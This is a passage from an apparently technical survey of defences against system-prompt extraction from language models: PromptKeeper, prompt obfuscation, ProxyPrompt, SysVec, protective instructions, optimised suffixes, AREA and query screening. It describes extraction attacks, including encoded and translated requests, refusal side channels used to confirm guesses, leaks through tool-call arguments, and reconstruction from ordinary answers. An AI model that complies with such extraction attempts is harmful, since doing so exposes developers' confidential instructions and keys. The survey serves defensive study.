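The provider prepares two reference distributions in advance. For the safe case, Jiang and colleagues removed the system prompt and asked the model for a list of example questions. For the leaking case, they restored the prompt and used a request meant to make the model leak it in several languages. As printed, however, the request is for translations of a short instruction to repeat the prompt, so a model that took it literally wouldn't leak anything. They calculated $M$ for the replies in each group and fitted a normal distribution to each set of values.

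For a new reply, PromptKeeper compares the heights of the two fitted curves at its value of $M$:

$$\Lambda=\frac{g_{\text{leak}}(M)}{g_{\text{safe}}(M)}.$$

This is a likelihood-ratio test that assumes a reply leaks the prompt unless $\Lambda$ is below a cut-off. The provider sets the cut-off so that a share $\alpha$ of leaking replies should fall below it and be missed. This tolerance $\alpha$ is 5% by default. Raising it leaves more replies unchanged, which preserves more of the prompt's intended behaviour but lets more leaks through.

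Suppose that $M$ averages −0.3 for leaking replies and −0.7 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. At $\alpha=5\%$, the test clears replies with $M$ below −0.55. It wrongly flags about 15% of safe replies, or about 30% if $M$ varies twice as much among real safe replies as in the fitted curve.

For two known distributions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test with the same rate of missed leaks, $\alpha$, clears more safe replies. In PromptKeeper, this guarantee applies only to the fitted curves, so the real rate may differ from $\alpha$. Even a real rate of 5% adds up over repeated attempts. If leaking replies pass the test independently, the chance that at least one of 16 gets through is 56%.

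When the test flags a reply, PromptKeeper discards it and generates a new one from a dummy prompt. The dummy has the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions that the model would follow anyway. Jiang and colleagues had the model draft it and then adjusted the length by hand. If a service streams its answers, PromptKeeper can test the text as it grows and switch to the dummy prompt partway through.

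### Results on 79 real prompts

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. The ordinary-query attack was output2prompt, using questions about the chatbot and its uses. The table gives embedding similarity, on a scale from −100 to 100, and token F1, from 0 to 100. The last row gives the attacks' scores when there is no system prompt to leak.

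| Defence | Llama similarity, adversarial | Llama similarity, ordinary | Llama F1, adversarial | Llama F1, ordinary | Mistral F1, adversarial | Mistral F1, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 | 56.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| Embedding filter, then regeneration | 78.7 | 89.1 | 25.7 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 33.8 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 | 13.2 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| No system prompt | 73.2 | 83.0 | 12.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |

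On Llama, adversarial queries recovered about as much with PromptKeeper as from a model with no prompt, while ordinary queries recovered slightly more. PromptKeeper removed about 75% of the excess similarity (the amount above the no-prompt score) on Llama, but only 59% on Mistral. Similarity on Mistral fell from 91.5 to 86.8, compared with a no-prompt score of 83.5. Measured by BLEU, PromptKeeper removed less than half of the excess on Mistral.

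These averages may understate the risk. The adversarial figures are means over 16 queries, but an attacker needs only the best one. The model that reconstructed prompts from ordinary answers was trained on undefended answers from GPT-3.5, so an attacker who retrained it on defended answers might recover more.

Jiang and colleagues measured adherence to the real prompt by having GPT-4 rate answers to questions that a model could not answer properly without that prompt's instructions. They plot the ratings but do not list them. They report that PromptKeeper balanced adherence and protection better than the other defences they tested. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 towards 0.5 improved adherence but slightly weakened protection.

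PromptKeeper requires token likelihoods, so it suits a provider that runs its own model. A developer who uses a closed model through an API often can't get these likelihoods. If the system prompt changes with each query, for example because it includes retrieved documents, the provider has to re-estimate the reference distributions each time.

### What the likelihood test measures

Jiang and colleagues state the two hypotheses as $I(r;p)>0$ for leakage and $I(r;p)=0$ for none, where $r$ is a single reply and $p$ a single prompt. But mutual information is always zero for one fixed prompt. Pointwise mutual information does apply to a single pair, and compares the reply's probability under this prompt with its probability across all possible prompts.

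PromptKeeper uses only the reply's probability under this prompt, expressed as the mean log-probability per token. Its test therefore measures which of the two sets of sample replies the reply more closely matches in predictability. A reply can be predictable without revealing anything. Suppose every token of a stock greeting has a probability of 0.9 under any prompt. Its $M$ is −0.11, so a test with a cut-off of −0.55 flags it as a leak, although it contains no information about the prompt.

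The opposite error, passing an answer that leaks the prompt, is more dangerous. Suppose a 20-token paraphrase of a secret rule has a probability of 0.5 per token under the real prompt and 0.25 per token across all prompts. It reveals 20 bits, but its $M$ is −0.69, so it passes. Averaging can also hide a short secret. If a 300-token answer contains a 12-token key that is almost certain given the prompt, and its other tokens average −0.7, the key raises $M$ only to −0.67.

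The provider could roughly estimate the reply's probability across all prompts by running the model a second time without the real prompt. The ratio of the reply's probability with the real prompt to this estimate could expose translated or encoded copies of the prompt, which are far more likely with it than without it. But a high ratio would also flag useful answers that depend on the prompt, so the provider would still have to decide how much leakage to tolerate.

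### An independent test

Yang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 50 real-world prompts, with 200 adversarial queries per model and about 5,000 ordinary queries. A language model rated leakage and answer quality from 1 to 10. The table compares PromptKeeper with four defences that only add wording to the prompt.

| Model | Leakage, PromptKeeper | Leakage, added wording | Quality, PromptKeeper | Quality, added wording |
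|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.58 | 5.37 to 6.08 | 3.99 | 7.11 to 7.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.85 | 5.63 to 7.09 | 5.57 | 7.13 to 7.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.53 | 5.25 to 6.39 | 4.45 | 6.00 to 7.09 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, where Jiang and colleagues had found almost complete protection against adversarial queries, PromptKeeper leaked slightly more than the best of the added wordings and gave worse answers. On Mistral, it leaked much less than the added wordings but again gave worse answers.

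Yang and colleagues blame the loss of quality on PromptKeeper's assumption that safe replies have similar likelihoods. Their prompts covered open-ended tasks, for which good answers vary widely, so PromptKeeper replaced many harmless replies. This doesn't explain why it missed leaks on Llama-3.1-8B. Their attacks included optimised queries and others collected from security communities, which may have produced leaks with likelihoods unlike those in PromptKeeper's single reference sample.

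### Refusals that confirm a guess

Simply refusing to answer when a filter detects a leak creates a side channel, because the decision to refuse depends on the system prompt.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email-drafting assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. They changed PromptKeeper to return nothing when it detected a leak, which hid the limit from anyone who asked for it directly. But an attacker could ask the assistant to repeat a series of guesses. The assistant repeated guesses far from 100 but returned nothing when a guess was close, whatever the value of $\alpha$. When they switched regeneration back on, the assistant repeated every guess.

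Such a search can be short. Suppose the limit is a whole number from 20 to 200, and the filter blocks any guess within 10 of it. Guesses spaced 21 apart will trigger a block within nine tries. Finding the edge of the blocked range, which gives the exact limit, then takes at most five more.

Overlap filters have the same weakness. If an attacker asks the model only to repeat a phrase and a 5-gram filter blocks the reply, the attacker learns that part of the phrase is in the prompt. Matching shorter runs of words stops smaller leaks but also lets the attacker confirm smaller pieces of the prompt.

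*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who learns from denial messages. The paper's defence bases its decisions on users' queries, without access to the prompt or the replies, so its denials can't confirm what the prompt contains.

Regeneration closes the side channel only if the attacker can't tell which prompt produced the reply. An attacker could ask the model to state a guess at the prompt and then do something that depends on the real one, such as give the chatbot's name. A missing name would show that PromptKeeper had switched to the dummy prompt. Generating a second reply may also cause a noticeable delay. The word-limit demonstration covers one prompt and doesn't test either possibility.

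### Tool calls and other visible channels

A filter on the final answer does not check the text that an agent may put into a search query, a web address or a request to another program, where an attacker may be able to see it.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured leaks of private data through such channels in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*. The attacker could see the arguments that the agent passed to a tool in one setting, and the tool's result echoed back in the other. Each test used 30 adversarial queries and five random seeds. The table gives the share of queries that leaked at least one private item.

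| Model | Tool-call arguments | Echoed tool result |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 31% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 100% |

When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit extraction cues from the queries, no leakage rate exceeded 7%. Most of the leakage therefore came from the attacks rather than the agent's normal work.

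The private data in their study came from tools, documents and the agent's memory rather than the system prompt, and the study didn't test an output filter. But a filter that checks only the final answer would not inspect the tool-call arguments in the first column. A system prompt could also leak through those arguments, because the model writes its tool calls with the prompt in context.

Checking every channel for exact matches would also miss some leaks. Huang and colleagues labelled 200 sampled outputs by hand and found that 100 revealed useful private information, 12 of which contained no exact match.

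Some tool calls also need to contain a secret. The travel planner described earlier had a mapping key in its prompt so it could request routes from the mapping service. A filter on its tool calls would have to allow the key in requests to that service and block it everywhere else.

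## Obfuscated and substitute prompts

In prompt obfuscation, the developer replaces the readable prompt with a substitute that produces nearly the same behaviour but is useless to anyone who reads it. An attacker who gets the model to repeat its instructions sees nonsense or an unrelated sentence. An output filter, by contrast, leaves the readable prompt in the model's context and is meant to stop it from leaking. A substitute must also make the model follow the confidential instructions, unlike PromptKeeper's dummy prompt, which is safe to reveal because it leaves them out.

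The substitute prompt can be a string of odd tokens, a set of vectors fed into the model in place of the prompt's words, or a vector added deeper inside the model.

### Matching the original's answers

Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, search for a "collision", a second prompt that makes the model answer as it does under the first. Write $s$ for the original prompt, $s'$ for the substitute and $\mathcal U$ for a set of ordinary queries. The search minimises

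$$\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}\big[\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}(s,s',u)+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}(s,s',u)\big].$$

The cross-entropy term penalises a substitute that makes the original's output tokens unlikely. The Kullback–Leibler term penalises differences between the token probabilities under the two prompts. The formula does not penalise a substitute for resembling the original's wording. Pape and colleagues start the search from random tokens and rely on it to end at a substitute unrelated to the original.

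The token version begins with ten random tokens and improves them with greedy coordinate gradient, the search method that Kaneko and Baldwin used for an attack. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising replacement tokens, tries them, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. It works on five output tokens at a time, with at most ten rounds each, and covers the first 15 tokens of the answers.

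A model's first layer looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, but later layers can also process vectors that match no token. The embedding version of the search can therefore adjust the vectors freely by gradient descent, and the result has no exact equivalent in text.

Pape and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the prompts were very short and combined a task, such as answering questions, with one of seven styles, such as a pirate accent. They optimised each substitute on 640 queries and tested it on 160 others, using eight measures to score how similar its answers were to the original prompt's. The table below shows two of these measures for questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The last column compares the original prompt's answers with a second random sample of answers from the same prompt.

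| Contents of the system prompt | Measure | No prompt | Token version | Embedding version | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and style | BLEU | 18.1 | 33.0 | 40.3 | 37.1 |
| Task and style | Embedding similarity | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Style only | BLEU | 17.5 | 35.5 | 40.6 | 36.0 |
| Task only | BLEU | 41.9 | 48.0 | 55.2 | 48.9 |

The embedding version's answers resemble the original's more than the original's answers resemble each other. Two prompts with identical behaviour would on average score the same as the last column, so the higher score doesn't mean that the copy is perfect. It suggests that the substitute's answers vary less and stay close to the most typical one. Pape and colleagues also evaluated the substitute on the test queries after every step and reported the best value for each measure, which favours it.

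They repeated the experiment with the leaked prompt of a custom GPT that plays an anime character. BLEU was 28.1 with no prompt, 40.4 with the embedding version of the prompt and 36.3 with the original.

### Attempts to recover the original

The token version preserves behaviour fairly well but reveals the instruction. For "Reply with a pirate accent", the search produced a jumble containing "Speak pirate tone". For the style-only prompts, the obfuscated text had an embedding similarity of 0.49 to the original, compared with 0.11 for random tokens. When Pape and colleagues penalised readable text, the jumble became harder to read, but the answers matched less well on every measure. They conclude that tokens which make a model behave a certain way also tend to describe that behaviour, and they recommend the embedding version.

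They attacked the embedding version in three ways. The black-box attack used the 105 adversarial queries from Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, with five replies to each. Between 2.5 and 18 of the 105 attacks on the original prompts, depending on the style, recovered every sentence word for word. No attack on the substitutes did so or reached a ROUGE-L recall of 0.9.

These scores could hardly have shown a leak, because the model no longer had the original wording to copy. In one published example, the protected model answers in pirate dialect without reciting any instructions. The reply reveals the only distinctive rule in the prompt, but the attack is scored as a failure.

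For the other two attacks, Pape and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and had stolen the vectors. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token mostly returned the random tokens the search had started from. The remaining attack searched for readable text that reproduces the substitute's answers. Its best version raised embedding similarity to the original from 0.27, the level for random text, to 0.34, and found phrases such as "Write English in pirate accents".

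Pape and colleagues call this last attack very unrealistic because it requires the vectors. But it uses them mainly to generate answers for the new text to match, so someone with the same open-weight model and a collection of the service's ordinary answers could try a weaker form of the search without stealing anything.

### ProxyPrompt adds a term for extraction

Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, also optimise embedding vectors, but they train the substitute for what happens when someone asks for the prompt. Let $\mathcal L(r\mid s',u)$ be the cross-entropy of a text $r$ when the model runs with substitute $s'$ and query $u$, and let $r_u$ be the original prompt's answer to $u$. Their search minimises

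$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}\mathcal L(r_u\mid s',u)\;+\;\mathcal L(t\mid s'\Vert d,\,a).$$

The utility term on the left keeps the answers to ordinary queries the same. In the extraction term on the right, $a$ is a plain request for the prompt and $t$ is the reply the model should give, "Stop stealing the prompts!" A model might ignore the request, which would give the search no useful signal. Zhuang and colleagues therefore append an instruction $d$ that tells the model to disclose its prompt when asked. They remove $d$ before deployment.

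The search for a proxy prompt starts from random vectors, usually as many as the original prompt has tokens. It makes 50 passes over 80 queries and keeps the version that does best on 20 other queries.

Zhuang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion), each with 88 system prompts. The prompts were for maths problems, role-play and three kinds of text classification. The researchers sent 193 adversarial queries from earlier papers and used a trained model to pick the reply most likely to contain the prompt. They counted a prompt as leaked if any sentence in that reply had the same meaning as a sentence in the prompt.

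The table compares ProxyPrompt with the baselines. The utility ratio is task performance with the defence divided by performance without it. The last column gives the worst result among the 15 combinations of model and task. The percentages in the first four rows are calculated from the leak rates published for each combination.

| Defence | Prompts protected | Lowest utility ratio |
|---|---|---|
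| None | 3.8% | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to disclose the prompt | 4.2% | 0.81 |
| Fake prompt before the real one | 6.1% | 0.90 |
| Attack detector | 9.1% | 1.00 |
| 5-gram overlap filter | 42.8% | 0.05 |
| Embedding vectors with the utility term only | 81.1% | 0.97 |
| ProxyPrompt | 94.7% | 0.93 |

ProxyPrompt's utility ratio averaged about 0.98. The overlap filter did worst on maths problems with the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because correct solutions reuse phrases from the worked examples in the prompt.

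ProxyPrompt leaked in 14 cases, all in text classification and 12 of them in the sentiment task. According to Zhuang and colleagues, these leaks revealed only the prompt's general purpose, which the proxy may need to retain to work.

The version with only the utility term is similar to the method of Pape and colleagues. It had no leaks by the word-matching score but 50 by the meaning-based score. Pape and colleagues' perfect black-box result may therefore hide similar leaks. ProxyPrompt's own leak rate may also be too low, because the model that picked the reply looks for tokens from the original prompt and could miss a good paraphrase.

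Complicated behaviour takes more data to copy. Zhuang and colleagues tried ProxyPrompt on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent may need more than 50 steps for a task such as finding an object, cooling it and putting it away. The utility ratio on three such tasks was 0.35 to 0.78 with 100 training queries and 0.78 to 1.00 with 400. None of the ALFWorld prompts leaked.

### A system prompt as an internal vector

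*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 27B often repeated a protective system prompt when users sent very long attacks. It recommends that developers who need to keep the prompt secret change the model's internal state instead. The best-tested method of this kind appears to be SysVec, which Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *You Can't Steal Nothing*.

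With SysVec, the context contains no system prompt at all. At one layer of the model, the software adds a fixed vector $v$ to the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find $v$, Cao and colleagues generated two answers to each of 800 questions, one with the text prompt and one without. They then adjusted $v$ to make the answers with the prompt more likely and the others less likely.

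They tested SysVec with five leaked custom GPT prompts on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o rated how similar the recovered text was to the real prompt, from 1 to 10. Across ten adversarial attacks, average ratings ranged from 3.6 to 8.4 without a defence and from 1.2 to 3.7 with SysVec. The next table gives results from a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, in which GPT-4o also rated how well the answers followed the original prompt.

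| Form of the system prompt | Answer quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.35 | 5.68 |
| SysVec | 7.32 | 2.94 |
| Embedding vectors | 6.41 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 5.84 | 2.98 |
| No prompt | 3.49 | Not given |

The embedding vectors in this table came from standard fine-tuning, so the result doesn't rank SysVec against ProxyPrompt. Because the leakage score is missing, we also can't tell whether 2.94 reflects a leak or whether a guess from a model with no prompt would score just as high.

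Cao and colleagues report one sign that some meaning does leak. When they repeated an attack, the replies differed in wording but were similar in meaning. An attacker who looks for a string that all the replies share would fail, but comparing the replies' meanings might work better.

### Wording and behaviour

All these methods try to preserve behaviour, which limits what they can hide. Suppose that for an ordinary query $q$, the substitute gives every possible response the same probability as the original prompt $P$ would. The mutual information $I(P;R\mid q)$ depends only on these probabilities and on how likely each prompt was beforehand, so it stays the same, as do min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage. An attacker who sees only the answer to $q$ learns as much about the original prompt as if the developer had never replaced it.

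For example, suppose a shop's refund limit is one of 16 equally likely amounts. Four refund requests that each halve the possibilities reveal the limit, whether the model uses the original prompt or a substitute that makes the same decisions. If the substitute decides differently 1% of the time, the four requests still identify the limit in at least 96% of cases. To hide the limit, a substitute would have to make so many wrong decisions that it would be useless to the shop.

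The substitute prompt provides protection because it can behave differently from the original on adversarial queries. Unlike the original, it doesn't let the model recite its instructions. If a prompt's entropy is split into meaning and wording, as it was earlier, obfuscation can protect the bits of wording that only a recital would reveal. It can also stop the model from stating a rule outright.

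Stealing the substitute itself also reveals only a limited amount. Pape et al. and Zhuang et al. use the original prompt only to prepare training queries and outputs and, in ProxyPrompt, to set the number of vectors. By the data processing inequality, the finished vectors can't contain more information about the original than this training material does. If an API key didn't influence the material, the vectors don't contain it. But an assistant that has to put its key into requests to a mapping service would need training examples that contain the key. Its substitute would have to be able to produce the key, and an adversarial query might make it do so.

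An attacker may not need the wording either. ProxyPrompt's utility term uses only the text of the original prompt's answers, so a competitor with the same open-weight model could run the same optimisation on answers collected from the service. If this worked, the competitor would have vectors that reproduce the service without seeing the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues found that five training queries were enough for high utility on Llama 3.1 8B. The competitor would still have to identify the underlying model and think of suitable queries, and randomly sampled answers would be noisier than the deterministic ones in the experiment. Zhuang and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the attacker has neither the weights nor the queries the application is meant for.

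### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

Obfuscation should help least against ordinary questions about what a chatbot does, like those Jiang and colleagues used against PromptKeeper. Yet researchers have hardly tested it against such questions.

Pape and colleagues sent only adversarial queries in their black-box test, and the main SysVec comparison also used adversarial attacks. Zhuang and colleagues ran one experiment with innocent-looking questions. They told GPT-4.1 mini to work out the prompt of a protected image-generation assistant, starting with general questions and avoiding direct requests for the full text. After ten rounds, it had not recovered the meaning of any sentence in the prompt. The experiment tested only one attacker and one prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini had not been trained to reconstruct prompts.

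We therefore don't know how much output2prompt, which reconstructs prompts from ordinary answers, would recover from an application with an obfuscated prompt. If the substitute's answers are close to the original's, output2prompt should recover the meaning about as well as it would from the original. It might recover less of the wording, because an imperfect substitute can fail to reproduce the small effects that particular words in the original have on the answers.

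A researcher could test this by asking a model the same ordinary questions with the original prompt, with the substitute and with no prompt, then running the same inverter on all three sets of answers. The results may depend on how the chatbot answers questions about itself when it uses the substitute. A customer who asks what the chatbot can do should get a correct answer, but ProxyPrompt trains the model to give a stock reply to a fairly similar question.

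### Who can use it, and at what cost

An embedding-based substitute requires control of the model's input layer, and SysVec requires access to a layer inside the model. A company that runs an open-weight model has both, but a developer who uses a closed model through an API usually has neither, because the API accepts system prompts only as text. Zheng and colleagues left ProxyPrompt out of their tests of commercial models for this reason. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that providers could optimise prompts for their customers, much as OpenAI fine-tunes models without releasing the weights, but the provider would still see the original prompt.

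The token version works through a text-only API, but creating it still requires the weights of a suitable model, and it reveals too much.

With 25 training queries and one H200 processor, ProxyPrompt's optimisation took five to eight minutes per prompt on the 3.8-billion-parameter model and 48 to 67 minutes on the 70-billion-parameter one. Pape and colleagues estimate that an experiment takes about four hours with the embedding version and 12 with the token version, including the tests of answer quality. These times are manageable for one valuable prompt, but the total would be large for a platform with many prompts. Cao and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that users created more than three million custom GPTs in two months. Protecting three million prompts at 48 minutes each would take 2.4 million processor-hours.

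These methods take little compute to run, and SysVec saves time because the model has no long prompt to process. In tests by Cao and colleagues, generating one token took about 0.015 seconds with SysVec, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 seconds with the text prompts. The methods also need little storage. Pape and colleagues found that fine-tuned adapters with similar performance were about 328 times larger than the embedding vectors.

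A developer who edits a protected rule has to run the optimisation again, so Zhuang and colleagues advise finalising the prompt first. Developers can add text that isn't sensitive without repeating the work. When the team appended an instruction about the chatbot's favourite colour to 20 role-play proxies on each of three models, all 60 followed it and none leaked. But the added text stays readable, so appending doesn't protect a confidential document that the application retrieves for each query.

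The vectors work only with the model for which the developer optimised them. This makes a stolen substitute hard to reuse with another model, but the developer has to optimise and test each prompt again whenever the model changes.

Testing matters more than it does with a text prompt, because the developer can't read the vectors to check which rules they contain. A rule that the training queries never exercised may be missing, and nobody will notice until a user's query calls for it. Auditors can't read the vectors either. Pape et al. and Zhuang et al. both warn that obfuscation could hide harmful instructions, and Pape et al. ask developers to tell auditors, where appropriate, that they use it.

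## Protective instructions and screening of queries

A developer who can only send text to a model can't use most obfuscation methods. Two simpler options are to instruct the model not to disclose the prompt and to screen users' queries, blocking suspicious ones before the model reads them.

### An instruction in the same context as the request

A protective instruction shares the model's context with the request it is meant to defeat, and training rewards the model for following both.

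Yang and colleagues looked for this conflict in the attention weights of three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 protective instructions and 200 adversarial queries into 200,000 cases per model. In each case, they averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to the protective instruction, $A_{\text{def}}$, and to the adversarial query, $A_{\text{adv}}$, and calculated

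$$\frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}}+A_{\text{adv}}}.$$

Successful attacks tended to have a lower ratio than failed ones, even at the first token of the answer. Yang and colleagues call this shift "attention drift". They traced it to the scores from which the model computes its attention weights. Tokens that better match what the model is about to write score higher. Because the model is writing a reply to the query, the query's tokens score slightly higher than the instruction's. Exponentiating the scores then widens the gap.

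On Llama-2-7B, the published averages would give the query's tokens only about 20% more attention than the instruction's, so any larger difference would have to come from a few tokens with much higher scores. The link between attention and leakage is also only a correlation. A query may draw more attention because the model is going to obey it, rather than the reverse.

### Fixed wordings

Das and colleagues compared three simple defences in their test framework, SPE-LLM. The first adds a safety instruction to the system prompt, the second puts safety instructions before and after it, and the third is an overlap filter on the output. The table gives the range of success rates, in percent, across three collections of prompts and three types of adversarial query.

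| Model | No defence | One instruction | Instructions before and after | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 67–99 | 0–17 | 0–5 | 0–32 |
| Falcon-3 | 54–95 | 1–79 | 0–6 | 1–7 |
| Gemma-2 | 68–89 | 65–75 | 19–68 | 0–21 |
| GPT-4 | 46–99 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80 | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |

The instructions worked almost perfectly on the two OpenAI models and poorly on Gemma-2. But the paper's reference for "Gemma-2" is to TxGemma, a version that Google specialised for drug development, so the result may not apply to the general-purpose model. The figures for a single instruction are identical for all three types of query, even where the rates without a defence differ by 30 percentage points, so they probably come from one measurement rather than three.

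Other tests used stronger attacks and found much less protection. In *PSM*, a one-sentence instruction reduced GPT-4.1 mini's leakage only from 59% to 51% against 59 attack templates. Nayan and colleagues placed instructions before and after the user's message, and two automated attacks still recovered 22% to 93% of prompts exactly, depending on the model and the attack. A leakage rate of zero against three handwritten queries is therefore weak evidence that an instruction will protect a prompt from stronger attacks.

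### A suffix written by a second model

*PSM* introduces Prompt Sensitivity Minimization, which searches for a better wording automatically. A second model writes a protective suffix, which the developer appends to the system prompt under its own label. The search needs only text access to both models.

Each candidate suffix gets a leakage score and a utility score. For leakage, the software sends 50 adversarial queries and calculates the ROUGE-L recall $\rho_a$ of each reply. It combines these values as

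$$L=\frac{1}{10}\ln\sum_{a=1}^{50}e^{10\rho_a}.$$

This is a smooth version of the maximum, so the most successful attacks dominate it. For utility, GPT-4o writes a model answer to each of a set of ordinary queries. The software measures how similar the target's answers are to these, with and without the suffix, and averages the ratio of the two similarities to get $U$. The search then minimises

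$$L+100\max(0,\,0.9-U),$$

which heavily penalises any suffix that lowers utility below 90%.

GPT-4o mini starts with five suffixes. After scoring them, the software shows the model the ten best suffixes so far, with their scores, and asks for five better ones. The search runs for up to ten rounds and can stop early once $L$ is below 0.65 and $U$ is at least 0.9. This stopping rule is fairly lenient because, with 50 attacks, $L$ is 0.39 even if nothing leaks, and it can be just below 0.65 while one attack still recovers 64% of the prompt's words.

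The tests covered three OpenAI models, with 30 application-style prompts and 30 short task instructions. The table gives the success rate in percent on the application-style prompts, as judged by a language model that also counts paraphrases as successes. None of these attacks was used in the search.

| Attacks | Defence | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 templates | None | 42 | 59 | 27 |
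| 59 templates | One-sentence instruction | 28 | 51 | 11 |
| 59 templates | 5-gram output filter | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| 59 templates | Optimised suffix | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Same, asking for another language | None | 35 | 59 | 17 |
| Same, asking for another language | 5-gram output filter | 32 | 48 | 11 |
| Same, asking for another language | Optimised suffix | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The suffix held up against translation, but the leakage score counts only words shared with the original, so it could miss a translated leak. The suffix's worst result in any test was 13%, against polite requests to GPT-5 mini.

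These rates are averages over attacks, so they don't measure how many prompts an attacker would obtain by trying all 59 templates. An average of 8% could mean that 8% of prompts leak to every template, or that every prompt leaks to about five of them.

Average utility was between 99.7% and 114.8%. A figure above 100% means that the suffix made the answers more like GPT-4o's, but not necessarily closer to what the developer wanted.

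### Explicit rules against encoded output

Some models refuse a direct request for their prompt but disclose it when a user asks for it in an encoded or structured form. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tried to prevent this by having a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrite short confidentiality notices as lists of explicit rules. The rules forbid revealing any part of the secret, describe which requests to refuse, and take priority over any user request.

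The table shows the percentage of system prompts that leaked when the request was for YAML, a structured text format.

| Model | Original notice | Explicit rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89 | 54 |
| Mistral Small | 66 | 24 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77 | 50 |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50 | 29 |

The rules helped every model, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to full protection. Other encodings, such as simple letter substitutions, usually leaked less to begin with and fell close to zero on several models. On Llama 3 8B, three of them leaked slightly more after the rewrite. (The paper's summary by category is hard to compare across models, because it seems to average over encodings for some models and to count a success with any encoding for others.)

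GPT-OSS-120B both wrote the defence and judged which replies counted as leaks. Sahu and colleagues did not test whether the longer rules made answers to ordinary queries worse.

### Trained vectors that strengthen the instruction

Yang and colleagues designed their own mitigation, Attention Re-Anchoring (AREA), to counter attention drift. It keeps the readable system prompt and the protective instruction, and adds a short series of trained embedding vectors just after the instruction. The training has three goals:

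- On ordinary queries, the first token of the answer should give more attention to the protective instruction than to the user's message.
- On adversarial queries, the model should reply with a fixed refusal sentence, which the instruction specifies.
- On ordinary queries, the token probabilities should stay close to those without the instruction and the vectors.

The training used 200 general-knowledge questions and only 20 adversarial queries, and took about nine minutes per prompt on one H200 processor. The next table gives leakage and answer quality, both rated from 1 to 10 by a language model, for the 50 real-world prompts that the team also used to test PromptKeeper.

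| Defence | Leakage: Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | Quality: Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 4.73 | 6.14 | 5.76 | 7.29 | 7.64 | 6.64 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.14 | 1.12 | Not tested | 4.34 | 5.34 | Not tested |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 3.98 | 4.36 | 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 | 1.40 | 2.06 | 6.53 | 7.13 | 6.27 |

AREA removed most of the leakage and kept most of the answer quality. Prompt obfuscation and SysVec leaked slightly less, but gave much worse answers than their developers had reported. Yang and colleagues think the training queries for those methods did not cover everything the real prompts required. Yang and colleagues were testing competitors of their own method, though, so another team should repeat the comparison.

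AREA's success doesn't settle whether attention drift causes leaks, because the training also teaches the refusal directly.

Among the defences in this section, only AREA was tested against attackers who knew how it worked. Queries designed to defeat it scored between 1.00 and 1.34 for leakage, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. In a further test, an automated attacker refined its queries over many rounds, and leakage rose slightly when it had only the model's replies to guide it. When the researchers selected its best queries by comparing the replies with the true prompt, embedding similarity reached about 0.67 after 90 rounds. This was as high as with the instruction alone in the main test, although the leaked text was mostly paraphrase.

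A real attacker can't compare replies with the true prompt, but could check whether several extractions agree. Giving less weight to the third training goal restored some of the protection.

Like most obfuscation methods, AREA requires the model's weights for training. The team converted AREA's vectors to ordinary tokens to run it in a framework that accepts only text. Three test agents protected this way still leaked much less than they did without a defence, and worked about as well.

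### Screening a sequence of queries

A screen on incoming queries leaves the system prompt and the model unchanged, but it has to recognise requests for the prompt. General security tools may not do this well. Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, caught only 38.3% of their adversarial queries.

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues built for prompt extraction, also checks how queries relate to one another. It works in three stages:

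1. A small language model gives each query a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
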